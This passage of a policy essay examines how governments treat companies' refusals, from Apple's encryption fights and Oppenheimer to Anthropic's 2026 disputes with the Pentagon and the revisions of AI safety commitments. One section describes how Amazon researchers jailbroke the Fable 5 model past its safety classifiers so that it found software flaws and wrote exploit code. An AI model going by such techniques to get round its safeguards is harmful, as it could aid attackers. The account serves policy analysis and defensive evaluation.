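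The critics' arguments changed much more. Damage to American business came up 21 times in the Clipper documents and only once in the Apple ones, although Schulze had nearly twice as many documents from the later debate. By 2016 critics were talking about hackers, data theft and attacks by foreign states. Apple described weakened encryption as a threat to millions of customers, and to the government agencies and critical infrastructure that use iPhones. In the theory's terms, Apple answered one securitizing move with another that had a different referent object.

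The counts are only a rough guide. Schulze chose documents that cite one another, which favours the most vocal participants, and he says his findings do not generalise. But the change he describes helps to explain why officials found Apple hard to isolate. They could not easily present its refusal as a threat to national security when people who used to run national security agencies defended it on national security grounds. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, argued that America was "simply more secure" with unbreakable encryption.

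The government moved towards that view in 2024. That autumn, American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had broken into several telephone companies. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, said in November that the hackers had stolen call records, compromised some people's private communications and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance. In December CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, the kind that had alarmed Comey ten years earlier.

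Critics of built-in access had long warned that foreign spies would target it, and the theft of surveillance information supports that warning, though it doesn't establish that the hackers got in through the wiretapping systems. The FBI kept its position and recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, by which it means encryption that still lets a company hand over readable data when a court orders it to.

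### The British order

In early 2025 the British government made a broader demand than the FBI had, giving Apple a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that such a notice obliges a company to maintain the ability to assist when a warrant arrives, which can include removing encryption, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The company may not reveal the notice without the government's permission.

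The notice from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts users' iCloud storage with keys Apple does not hold. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* cites a court filing that described the access sought as covering the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world. The Home Office told Computer Weekly that such notices preserve "existing and long-standing" powers against terrorism and serious crime.

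Apple withdrew the setting from Britain in February 2025 and sued. According to The Record, it repeated that it had never built a backdoor or master key "and we never will". Apple kept that promise but still gave the government most of what it wanted within Britain, because customers there who had not already turned the setting on lost the chance to use it, and Apple can still read much of what they store. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) describes the withdrawal as apparent compliance.

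The strongest resistance to Britain's demand came from Washington. Donald Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China". In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. Six months later the same administration was punishing an American company for refusing one of its own demands. Its opposition to Britain makes sense if the aim was to protect Americans' data from a foreign state, but it is hard to see as general respect for companies that refuse government demands.

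Britain soon issued a new notice. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*, citing the *Financial Times*, says it covers only British users. Apple challenged the notice in July 2026, and Liberty (2026), a civil rights group with a related case, reported the complaint in August.

The government wanted neither to confirm nor to deny that any notice existed. On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, rejected that position and confirmed that Apple had received one (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. A full hearing is due in the first half of 2027, and part of it will probably be held in secret.

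A government spokesperson responded by citing terrorists, child abusers and organised crime groups, threats similar to those Comey had raised. The spokesperson added that decisions about public safety should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Pentagon officials had made much the same argument about Anthropic.

### Whether the threat claim ever loses

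Hardly anyone in Washington now proposes to treat ordinary commercial encryption as a weapon because foreigners might buy it. But people still argue, despite losing particular disputes, that encryption endangers the public by shutting out the police. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* traces the American struggle over backdoors to the early 1990s, and the argument has returned since then with new products and new attacks.

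The "going dark" warning keeps returning partly because it contains some truth. Police do lose evidence, and each new kind of encrypted device gives them fresh examples. The disputes also tend to end before anyone settles the principle. In securitization terms, the FBI's move in 2016 was unfinished, because one judge accepted its request, another refused a similar one, no higher court ruled, Congress passed no law, and the bureau found another way into the phone.

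Britain's Parliament instead put the power to give companies such orders into an ordinary statute, so a minister no longer needs an attack or a frightened public to use it. This makes the government's claim to the power less dramatic and probably more likely to last.

### What Apple had, and what Anthropic had

Apple's refusal helped its business because customers wanted secure phones. Its competitors shared its interest, so Facebook, Google, Microsoft and others supported it in court. Anthropic, by contrast, lost a customer when it refused, which gave its rivals a chance to replace it.

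Apple could also build its position into the product by designing a phone that it could not open, so a government had to make it write new software. Anthropic's two restrictions were only promises by the customer. The FBI went to a judge before it tried to force Apple to act, and Pym gave the company five business days to object. Hegseth announced Anthropic's punishment before any hearing, and the company had to sue to get one.

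In other respects Anthropic had the better position. The FBI was investigating an attack that had killed 14 people and had a warrant for a particular phone, whereas the Pentagon could not point to any operation that the two restrictions had stopped. The Pentagon had also accepted both restrictions when it began using Claude Gov, while the FBI had never agreed to Apple's encryption. Anthropic could also offer to step aside and let the Pentagon use another supplier. Apple had no such option, because it had already sold the phone and for a time nobody else seemed able to open it. The FBI dropped its case against Apple when it found somebody else to open the phone, but the Pentagon designated Anthropic even though other suppliers were available.

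## Which refusals governments treat as threats

The Trump administration punished Anthropic in early 2026 for limiting what the Pentagon could do with Claude. Within weeks it was working with the company on a model that Anthropic was keeping from the public. It later forced Anthropic to restrict two models further than the company wanted, and in December it welcomed Anthropic's decision to withhold a discovery about encryption. Officials evidently object only to some kinds of restraint, and a few older cases help narrow down which.

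### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and after the war he chaired a committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Its members doubted that the existing design would work. Oppenheimer and five other members added that such a bomb might become "a weapon of genocide".

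President Harry Truman overruled them in January 1950, and Oppenheimer kept his security clearance. Other physicists found a better design, which Oppenheimer later called "technically sweet", and the United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952.

A year after that test, a former congressional aide, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The AEC suspended his clearance. Most of its charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives and a false story he had told security officers in 1943, but it also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb even after Truman's decision. A three-member board found him loyal, but two of its members voted against restoring his clearance, partly because he had not enthusiastically supported the hydrogen bomb. In June 1954, a day before the clearance would have expired, four of the five AEC commissioners also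 voted against him. They said they had relied on his character and associations and attached no importance to his views in the 1949 debate. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision in December 2022 because the AEC had broken its own rules.

Oppenheimer only loosely resembles a company that refuses to supply something, because he was an adviser who withheld his support. But the board used his opinions as evidence of whether the government could trust him, much as Emil Michael later used Anthropic's. Officials had tolerated Oppenheimer's opinions for four years before anyone included them in a list of charges.

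### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, a programme that used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Google was one of the contractors. When its role became public in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and in June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Google also published a pledge not to build AI for weapons, but later changed the pledge.

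The accusations that followed were mostly about China. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee in March 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. President Trump complained that Google was helping China's military and not America's. That July the investor Peter Thiel said the company's conduct seemed treasonous, and Trump promised to look into it. Within days his treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that he and Trump had found nothing to worry about.

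This was a securitizing move, but it came with no measures against Google. The Pentagon found other contractors for Maven and kept doing business with Google, one of the four companies it chose for AI awards in 2025.

### Starlink near Crimea

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, where Starlink had no coverage. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to turn it on there. He refused because he feared the attack would lead to a much wider war, possibly a nuclear one. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had cut off existing coverage, but later corrected this.

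The refusal became public that October, when the political analyst Ian Bremmer wrote that Musk had told him about it. Isaacson's book gave a fuller account a year later. A Ukrainian presidential adviser then accused Musk of letting the fleet go on firing missiles at cities, and the Senate Armed Services Committee looked into it. But according to Isaacson, senior American officials had heard Musk's reasons at the time. The Pentagon still signed a contract in 2023 to pay for Starlink in Ukraine. Colin Kahl, who had negotiated with Musk for the Pentagon over who would pay, told the *New Yorker* he had thought it important to treat Musk like a statesman.

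### Mythos and the number of people who could use it

Anthropic released Mythos on 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products. Only a small group of companies could use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). Anthropic said it limited access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a public release would endanger critical infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) cites the company's claim that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, some decades old.

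The White House did not call this a threat. After Dario Amodei's visit on 17 April, it described the talks as "productive and constructive", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported.

By the end of the month, however, officials thought Anthropic was sharing the model too widely. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House opposed the company's plan to add about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to 120. One objection was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many. The company replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* describes the White House as opposing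 wider civilian access "while drafting paperwork to expand its own".

### The government's own restrictions in June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either version without a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied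 countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

The order gave no details of the danger. The government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several found the same flaws and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

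Anthropic also explained why Fable 5 was supposed to block such ordinary requests. It uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and stop dangerous requests, and it sets them to stop many requests that are probably harmless too. A jailbreak can get some of these probably harmless requests through without giving an attacker anything especially useful, and Anthropic thought the Amazon technique had done only that. The company was defending its own product, but the comparison with weaker models is the right test of whether Fable 5 had made attackers more capable.

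Officials had reason to act quickly, because a newly released model had rare hacking ability, somebody had reportedly already got past its safeguards, and they could not immediately tell how far the technique went. The scope of the order is much harder to defend. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found some factual basis for fearing use by foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for applying those grounds to every foreigner in the world. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also told companies in three published opinions since 2009 that letting people use software remotely was not an export, and a bill to let it control such access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

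On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and four days later the department lifted all the controls. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Christopher Padilla, who had run export controls under President George W. Bush, told CyberScoop that the end of the controls was good news, but criticised the administration for making policy ad hoc.

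Two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. This was a request, not an order, so OpenAI could in theory have refused, though it had just watched Anthropic lose two products in an evening. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. The administration ended the restriction in early July after the Commerce Department tested the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

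So the state did impose restrictions that the companies had not chosen. Both had already built safeguards and wanted to sell the models more widely than officials would allow. In this respect the June controls were much more like the encryption controls of the 1990s than the Pentagon dispute. They also put no limit on what American officials could do with a model. Anthropic had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds. In June it complained that there was no such process.

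### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

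Officials responded warmly. gHale (2026) reports in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the NSA said the companies had disclosed their findings responsibly, and that it had already urged operators of national security systems on 2 December to move faster to newer encryption standards. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the White House circulated the companies' statement on X, along with one by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to "our national security".

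The arrangement resembles the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s and has a similar drawback. Outside experts cannot check findings they have not seen, and the NSA has learned of weaknesses that it could in principle use for eavesdropping while others are still replacing their systems. Withholding the findings is probably still right, since attackers could use a published method long before most organisations had changed their encryption. But the companies did not refuse the government anything, so its approval is not evidence that it would accept a refusal.

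### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the June controls, because there the government was the one doing the refusing.

| Case | Who was denied, and what | State's dependence | Substitutes | Public at the time? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer, 1949–54 | US government: his support for the hydrogen bomb | Low by 1954 | Yes, other physicists had built it | No, the advice was secret | Loss of clearance, vacated in 2022 |
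| Google and Maven, 2018 | Pentagon: further work on drone video | Low | Yes | Yes | Accusations, no sanction |
| Starlink, 2022 | Ukraine: coverage near Crimea | Very high for Ukraine | Hardly any | Yes, within weeks | Criticism, a Senate inquiry and a Pentagon contract |
| Anthropic's contract terms, 2026 | Pentagon: two uses of Claude | High | Yes, after a changeover of months | Yes | Designation and a ban across the government |
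| Mythos, April 2026 | The public and most companies: the model | Growing | Few | Yes | Cooperation, then pressure to admit fewer users |
| Encryption weaknesses, December 2026 | The public and possible attackers: the methods | High, for early warning | Few | Yes, but without the methods | Official praise |

These six cases can prove very little. The table includes only cases that somebody wrote about, and a firm that quietly declines to bid for a weapons contract usually leaves no record, so the table almost certainly makes conflict look more common than it is. Three of the cases involve Anthropic. Those three all happened in one year under one administration, and each affected the next. The six cases are more useful for finding where a theory fails than for confirming one, because they differ in so many ways that a determined reader could make nearly any theory fit.

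### Denying the state or denying its adversaries

One explanation is that governments attack restrictions that limit their own access to AI capabilities but tolerate those that keep the capabilities from their adversaries. Anthropic's experience this year fits this explanation fairly well. Within a few weeks, the same US administration denounced Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes and worked with the company while it withheld Mythos from nearly everyone else.

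However, Mythos and the encryption weaknesses were both kept from adversaries while the government got early access, so it is unclear whether officials valued the access or the denial to adversaries. The argument over adding 70 organisations to the Mythos group suggests that access mattered a great deal, because the newcomers were companies and not foreign spies. Officials may have feared leaks, but they were also protecting their own access.

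Maven fits this explanation worst, because Google publicly refused the Pentagon something it wanted and no sanction followed. It is hard to defend the explanation by arguing that Google denied the Pentagon very little because other contractors could do the work. Pete Hegseth told Amodei in February 2026 that he too had many other vendors, and he punished Anthropic anyway. Apple's 2016 refusal also fits poorly, because prosecutors went to court over it but never tried to drive the company out of government business.

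### Dependence

Dependence might turn a disagreement into a threat, because a refusal can do real harm to a state that relies on the product. Project Maven supports this, because Google's departure was only an inconvenience and the Pentagon did not treat it as a threat. The Pentagon's reaction to Anthropic also supports it, because Claude was then the only frontier model on its classified networks.

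But dependence also protects a supplier. Ukraine could not punish Musk without risking communications its soldiers relied on daily. The United States could have punished him, but it wanted Starlink to keep working in Ukraine, so it negotiated and paid. Anthropic was in more danger because the Pentagon relied on Claude enough to resent the restrictions but expected to replace it within six months. On this view, a supplier is most at risk of punishment when its customer needs the product now but expects to be able to replace it soon.

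That version fits five of the six cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the version has two adjustable parts. The exception is Oppenheimer. By 1954 the government had its hydrogen bomb and hardly needed his advice. His clearance was about to lapse, and the AEC could have let it expire. Dependence cannot explain why officials instead held a hearing lasting several weeks to revoke it.

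### Party politics

Trump called Anthropic "a radical left, woke company" in the post that ordered agencies to stop using its products. The post, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced, gives some support to the view that the dispute was about party politics. So does Oppenheimer's case, since he had many left-wing friends and lost his clearance at the height of the anti-Communist campaigns of the 1950s.

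The Mythos release fits this explanation worst. Neither the company's politics nor the president changed between February and April, but the White House went from denouncing Anthropic to inviting its chief executive in for talks. Anthropic was also one of six companies that signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments, in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Perhaps officials needed Mythos badly enough to set aside their political dislike of the company.

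The older cases also give little support to the partisan explanation. Although Trump often accused Google of bias against conservatives, his administration cleared it in 2019 after looking into its work in China. Musk had publicly turned against the Democrats by the time he refused Ukraine's request, and a Democratic administration gave his company a contract the following year. Party hostility probably affects how harshly officials talk and how far they extend a penalty, but it is a poor guide to which refusals they will call a threat.

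### Who gets to decide

Anthropic clashed with the government in February 2026, when officials thought its limits were too strict, and again in June, when they thought them too loose. Both times, officials wanted to set the limits themselves. They got something close to that in December, when the companies consulted them on what to disclose and when. Governments may care more about who makes the decision than about how cautious a developer is.

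The Oppenheimer case fits this, because the board faulted him for pressing his own judgment on a policy the president had settled. Google's case also fits, if leaving a project challenges the Pentagon's authority less than staying and setting conditions does. But Anthropic had also offered to leave. And Musk made a decision about a military operation during a war, based on his own judgment of the nuclear risk, which is much closer to the "veto power" Hegseth complained of than anything Anthropic did.

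## What has happened to voluntary safety commitments under pressure

Officials who attacked a company's limits usually objected that a private firm had set them. Companies also wrote most of their other safety promises, and since 2024 they have been rewriting them, often without any official asking them to. This makes it hard to judge how well such a promise survives when a government wants it dropped. A company that weakens a promise may be giving in to a threat, pursuing a contract or keeping up with a rival, and the new wording can look the same in each case.

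### What each promise binds a company to

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to have testers search their models for dangerous flaws before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The commitments are mostly about procedure, so a company could carry out all of them and still release a dangerous model. None of them restricts military use.

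Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own thresholds and would judge for itself whether it had reached them.

Anthropic published the first voluntary safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Most frameworks consist of if-then promises. For example, if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company will add certain safeguards before releasing it. A company can amend its framework whenever it likes, although some laws now require the largest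 developers to publish one.

OpenAI and Google put their limits on military use in public policies, which they could change on their own. Anthropic's were in a contract with the Pentagon, so neither side could change them without the other's agreement. Anthropic still gave up most of them in the autumn of 2025, after the Pentagon asked it to.

### How well companies have kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

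A low score could mean that a company broke its promise, or only that it did not disclose how it was keeping it. Companies have fair reasons not to reveal how they protect model weights from theft, so the figure for model weights probably understates what they do. The researchers themselves complained that companies had made promises without disclosing enough for anyone to check them.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. The study graded only the written frameworks, so a company could score badly and still keep every commitment it had made.

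Neither study can show what happens inside a company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a safety test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They want independent auditors to see confidential material, as financial auditors do, but think the most thorough kinds of audit are not yet feasible.

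Both sets of scores predate the Pentagon's threats over usage restrictions. At that time, the government was mostly encouraging companies to make more promises, and companies were already falling well short of the ones they had made, or at least of proving that they kept them.

### OpenAI and Google drop their military limits

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses of its models. On 10 January it published a new version that dropped those words but still banned using its models to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the old wording had left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

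That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because OpenAI could have written an exception for cybersecurity but removed the whole category instead. There is no public evidence that an official threatened the company. The evidence that revenue was a motive is better, since the change opened a large market and the Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million the next year.

In 2018, when employees objected to its work on Project Maven, Google published a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". The list included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Google removed the entire list on 4 February 2025. In a post that day, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis referred to a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that companies and governments that share democratic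 values should work together on AI that supports national security.

Google made this change two weeks after President Trump took office and may have wanted to please the new administration, but its executives cited competition between countries as a reason, and OpenAI had dropped its own ban a year earlier under President Biden. The Pentagon is not known to have demanded the change. Five months after the change, Google received the same kind of award as OpenAI.

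Revenue and government pressure are difficult to separate when the government is the customer, but an offer of business differs from a threat of a penalty beyond losing it. Companies loosened their restrictions considerably before anyone threatened such a penalty. OpenAI in 2024 and Google in 2025 seem to have responded to offers. Anthropic seems to have done the same when it dropped most of its restrictions, since the U.S. court record contains no threat of a designation until February 2026.

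### Clauses about less careful rivals

Several companies have also reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor operates without them. OpenAI added such a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

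Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made a similar point in its framework that February. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said that it would also press the US government to act in that case.

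The reasoning behind these clauses is decent. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, keeping a similar model off the market prevents little harm. But the clauses also mean that one careless developer can free all the others from their promises, and each company decides for itself whether its rival's safeguards are comparable. The clauses are strong evidence that companies feared competition, since they deal directly with it and officials do not seem to have asked for them.

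### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models grew more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready in time.

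On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped that promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but moved stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, to the list of industry recommendations. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

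Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay, but only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace or greatly speed up a large team of top researchers. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else with such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

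Neither case covers a developer with a dangerous model and a careless rival close behind, which is when it would lose the most by keeping a promise to pause. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. The company's promise, which used to depend on how dangerous its own models were, now in effect depends on its position in a race.

In exchange, it promised to publish regular Risk Reports, which estimate the overall danger from its models, and a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself. By July it had revised the policy four more times. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as giving the company's oversight trust a say in choosing outside reviewers, while others loosened it, such as letting fewer employees see the full reports.

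Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* pointed out that Anthropic's announcement did not mention the Pentagon, although Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the same day. This timing is the main evidence that government pressure caused the change, but it is weak. Hegseth wanted Claude without usage restrictions, and he gained nothing from a change in when Anthropic would pause training. A source told KRDO that the two matters were "separate and unrelated". Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, gave better evidence that the change was not a response to the Pentagon. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he had been pushing for it for about a year, which would mean he began well before the dispute. He was defending his own work, but many colleagues would have known if this was false.

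The evidence for competition is much stronger. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei spoke in an interview of "commercial pressure" and of rivals working under looser rules, although his colleague Jared Kaplan told *Time* that the motive was safety. Both can be true, since Anthropic believes it makes AI safer by staying near the front. That belief is convenient for a company that sells AI, which is a reason to want evidence beyond the company's word.

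Karnofsky also gave a reason that has little to do with rivals. Under the old policy, if staff concluded that a model had crossed a high threshold, the company would have had to stop, perhaps for years, because nobody knew how to build the required safeguards. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of the threshold, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. A promise to stop can therefore make a company less honest about when it should. Anthropic (2026) added that its tests were too ambiguous to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

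The government did contribute, mainly through inaction. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its strictest promises applied, governments would be helping to enforce similar rules on everyone. It blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" for the fact that they were not. Karnofsky wrote that this was not recent news and had not prompted the revision.

Opinions differ on how much was lost. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered such commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were also dismayed at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Karnofsky went further and wrote that he did not believe a policy like this one would make any leading AI company slow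 down significantly by itself. If he is right, the revision mostly revealed that the old promise was never very durable.

### What rivals agreed with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth denounced Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the contract and lists three red lines: mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two are close to Anthropic's.

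The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It forbids them from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit adds little to the existing rules. If the Pentagon decided that a certain drone needed no human control, the clause would not apply to it. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limit. But in the published wording, only the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is cited with a date, which might tie the contract to that version.

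The surveillance limit became firmer on 2 March, when OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the Pentagon must not intentionally use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". They extended this to personal data that the government buys, the gap in the law that had worried Amodei. The Pentagon also said that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the models. The limit does not cover accidental collection, and its opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", leave room for argument. Still, the Pentagon accepted a written restriction on surveillance from OpenAI one day before Hegseth signed the designation of Anthropic, so officials were evidently willing to accept some limits of this kind, at least from a supplier they had not quarrelled with.

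OpenAI relies more on technical controls than on contract wording. It says that its models run only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones, that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters and can update them, and that its security-cleared staff stay involved. If so, OpenAI can see and block misuse in a way that Anthropic never could, and it has more power than Anthropic had to interfere with a model in use. Emil Michael had called that power an unacceptable threat when he believed Anthropic had it. The contract language OpenAI published does not include a clause guaranteeing its discretion over the safety filters.

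OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, argues that this remedy means little, because Anthropic had also assumed it was free to walk away. She sees some value in OpenAI's technical limits, but argues that any safety term in a military contract now depends on the government's willingness to respect it. OpenAI opposed the designation. It said it had signed partly to calm the dispute, and had asked the Pentagon to offer other companies the same terms.

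Google accepted weaker limits in late April. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, citing the news site The Information, quotes a clause under which the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is softer than "shall not", and the parties did not define "appropriate". According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, the contract also gives Google no right "to control or veto" lawful government decisions.

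Google must also adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that his employer was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google could not enforce such language if the Pentagon ignored it. But a military lawyer could still cite even a weak clause when advising against a use.

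On 1 May the Pentagon announced that eight companies would supply AI for its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The agreements are for "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026). In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), a Pentagon spokesperson said some of the companies were still finalising details. The public has not seen most of these contracts, so they may contain other limits.

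Anthropic's punishment may have encouraged rivals to accept these terms, but this is hard to show. Hegseth had already ordered in January that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language, and the other companies may have been willing to sign anyway.

### What a refusal costs

The threat of a designation matters even to a company that never receives one, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a fictional developer called Dogwood has a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon wants it to drop a usage restriction. Dogwood values the restriction at $300 million, a guess at what it would pay to keep staff who might resign, protect its reputation and prevent a use it considers dangerous.

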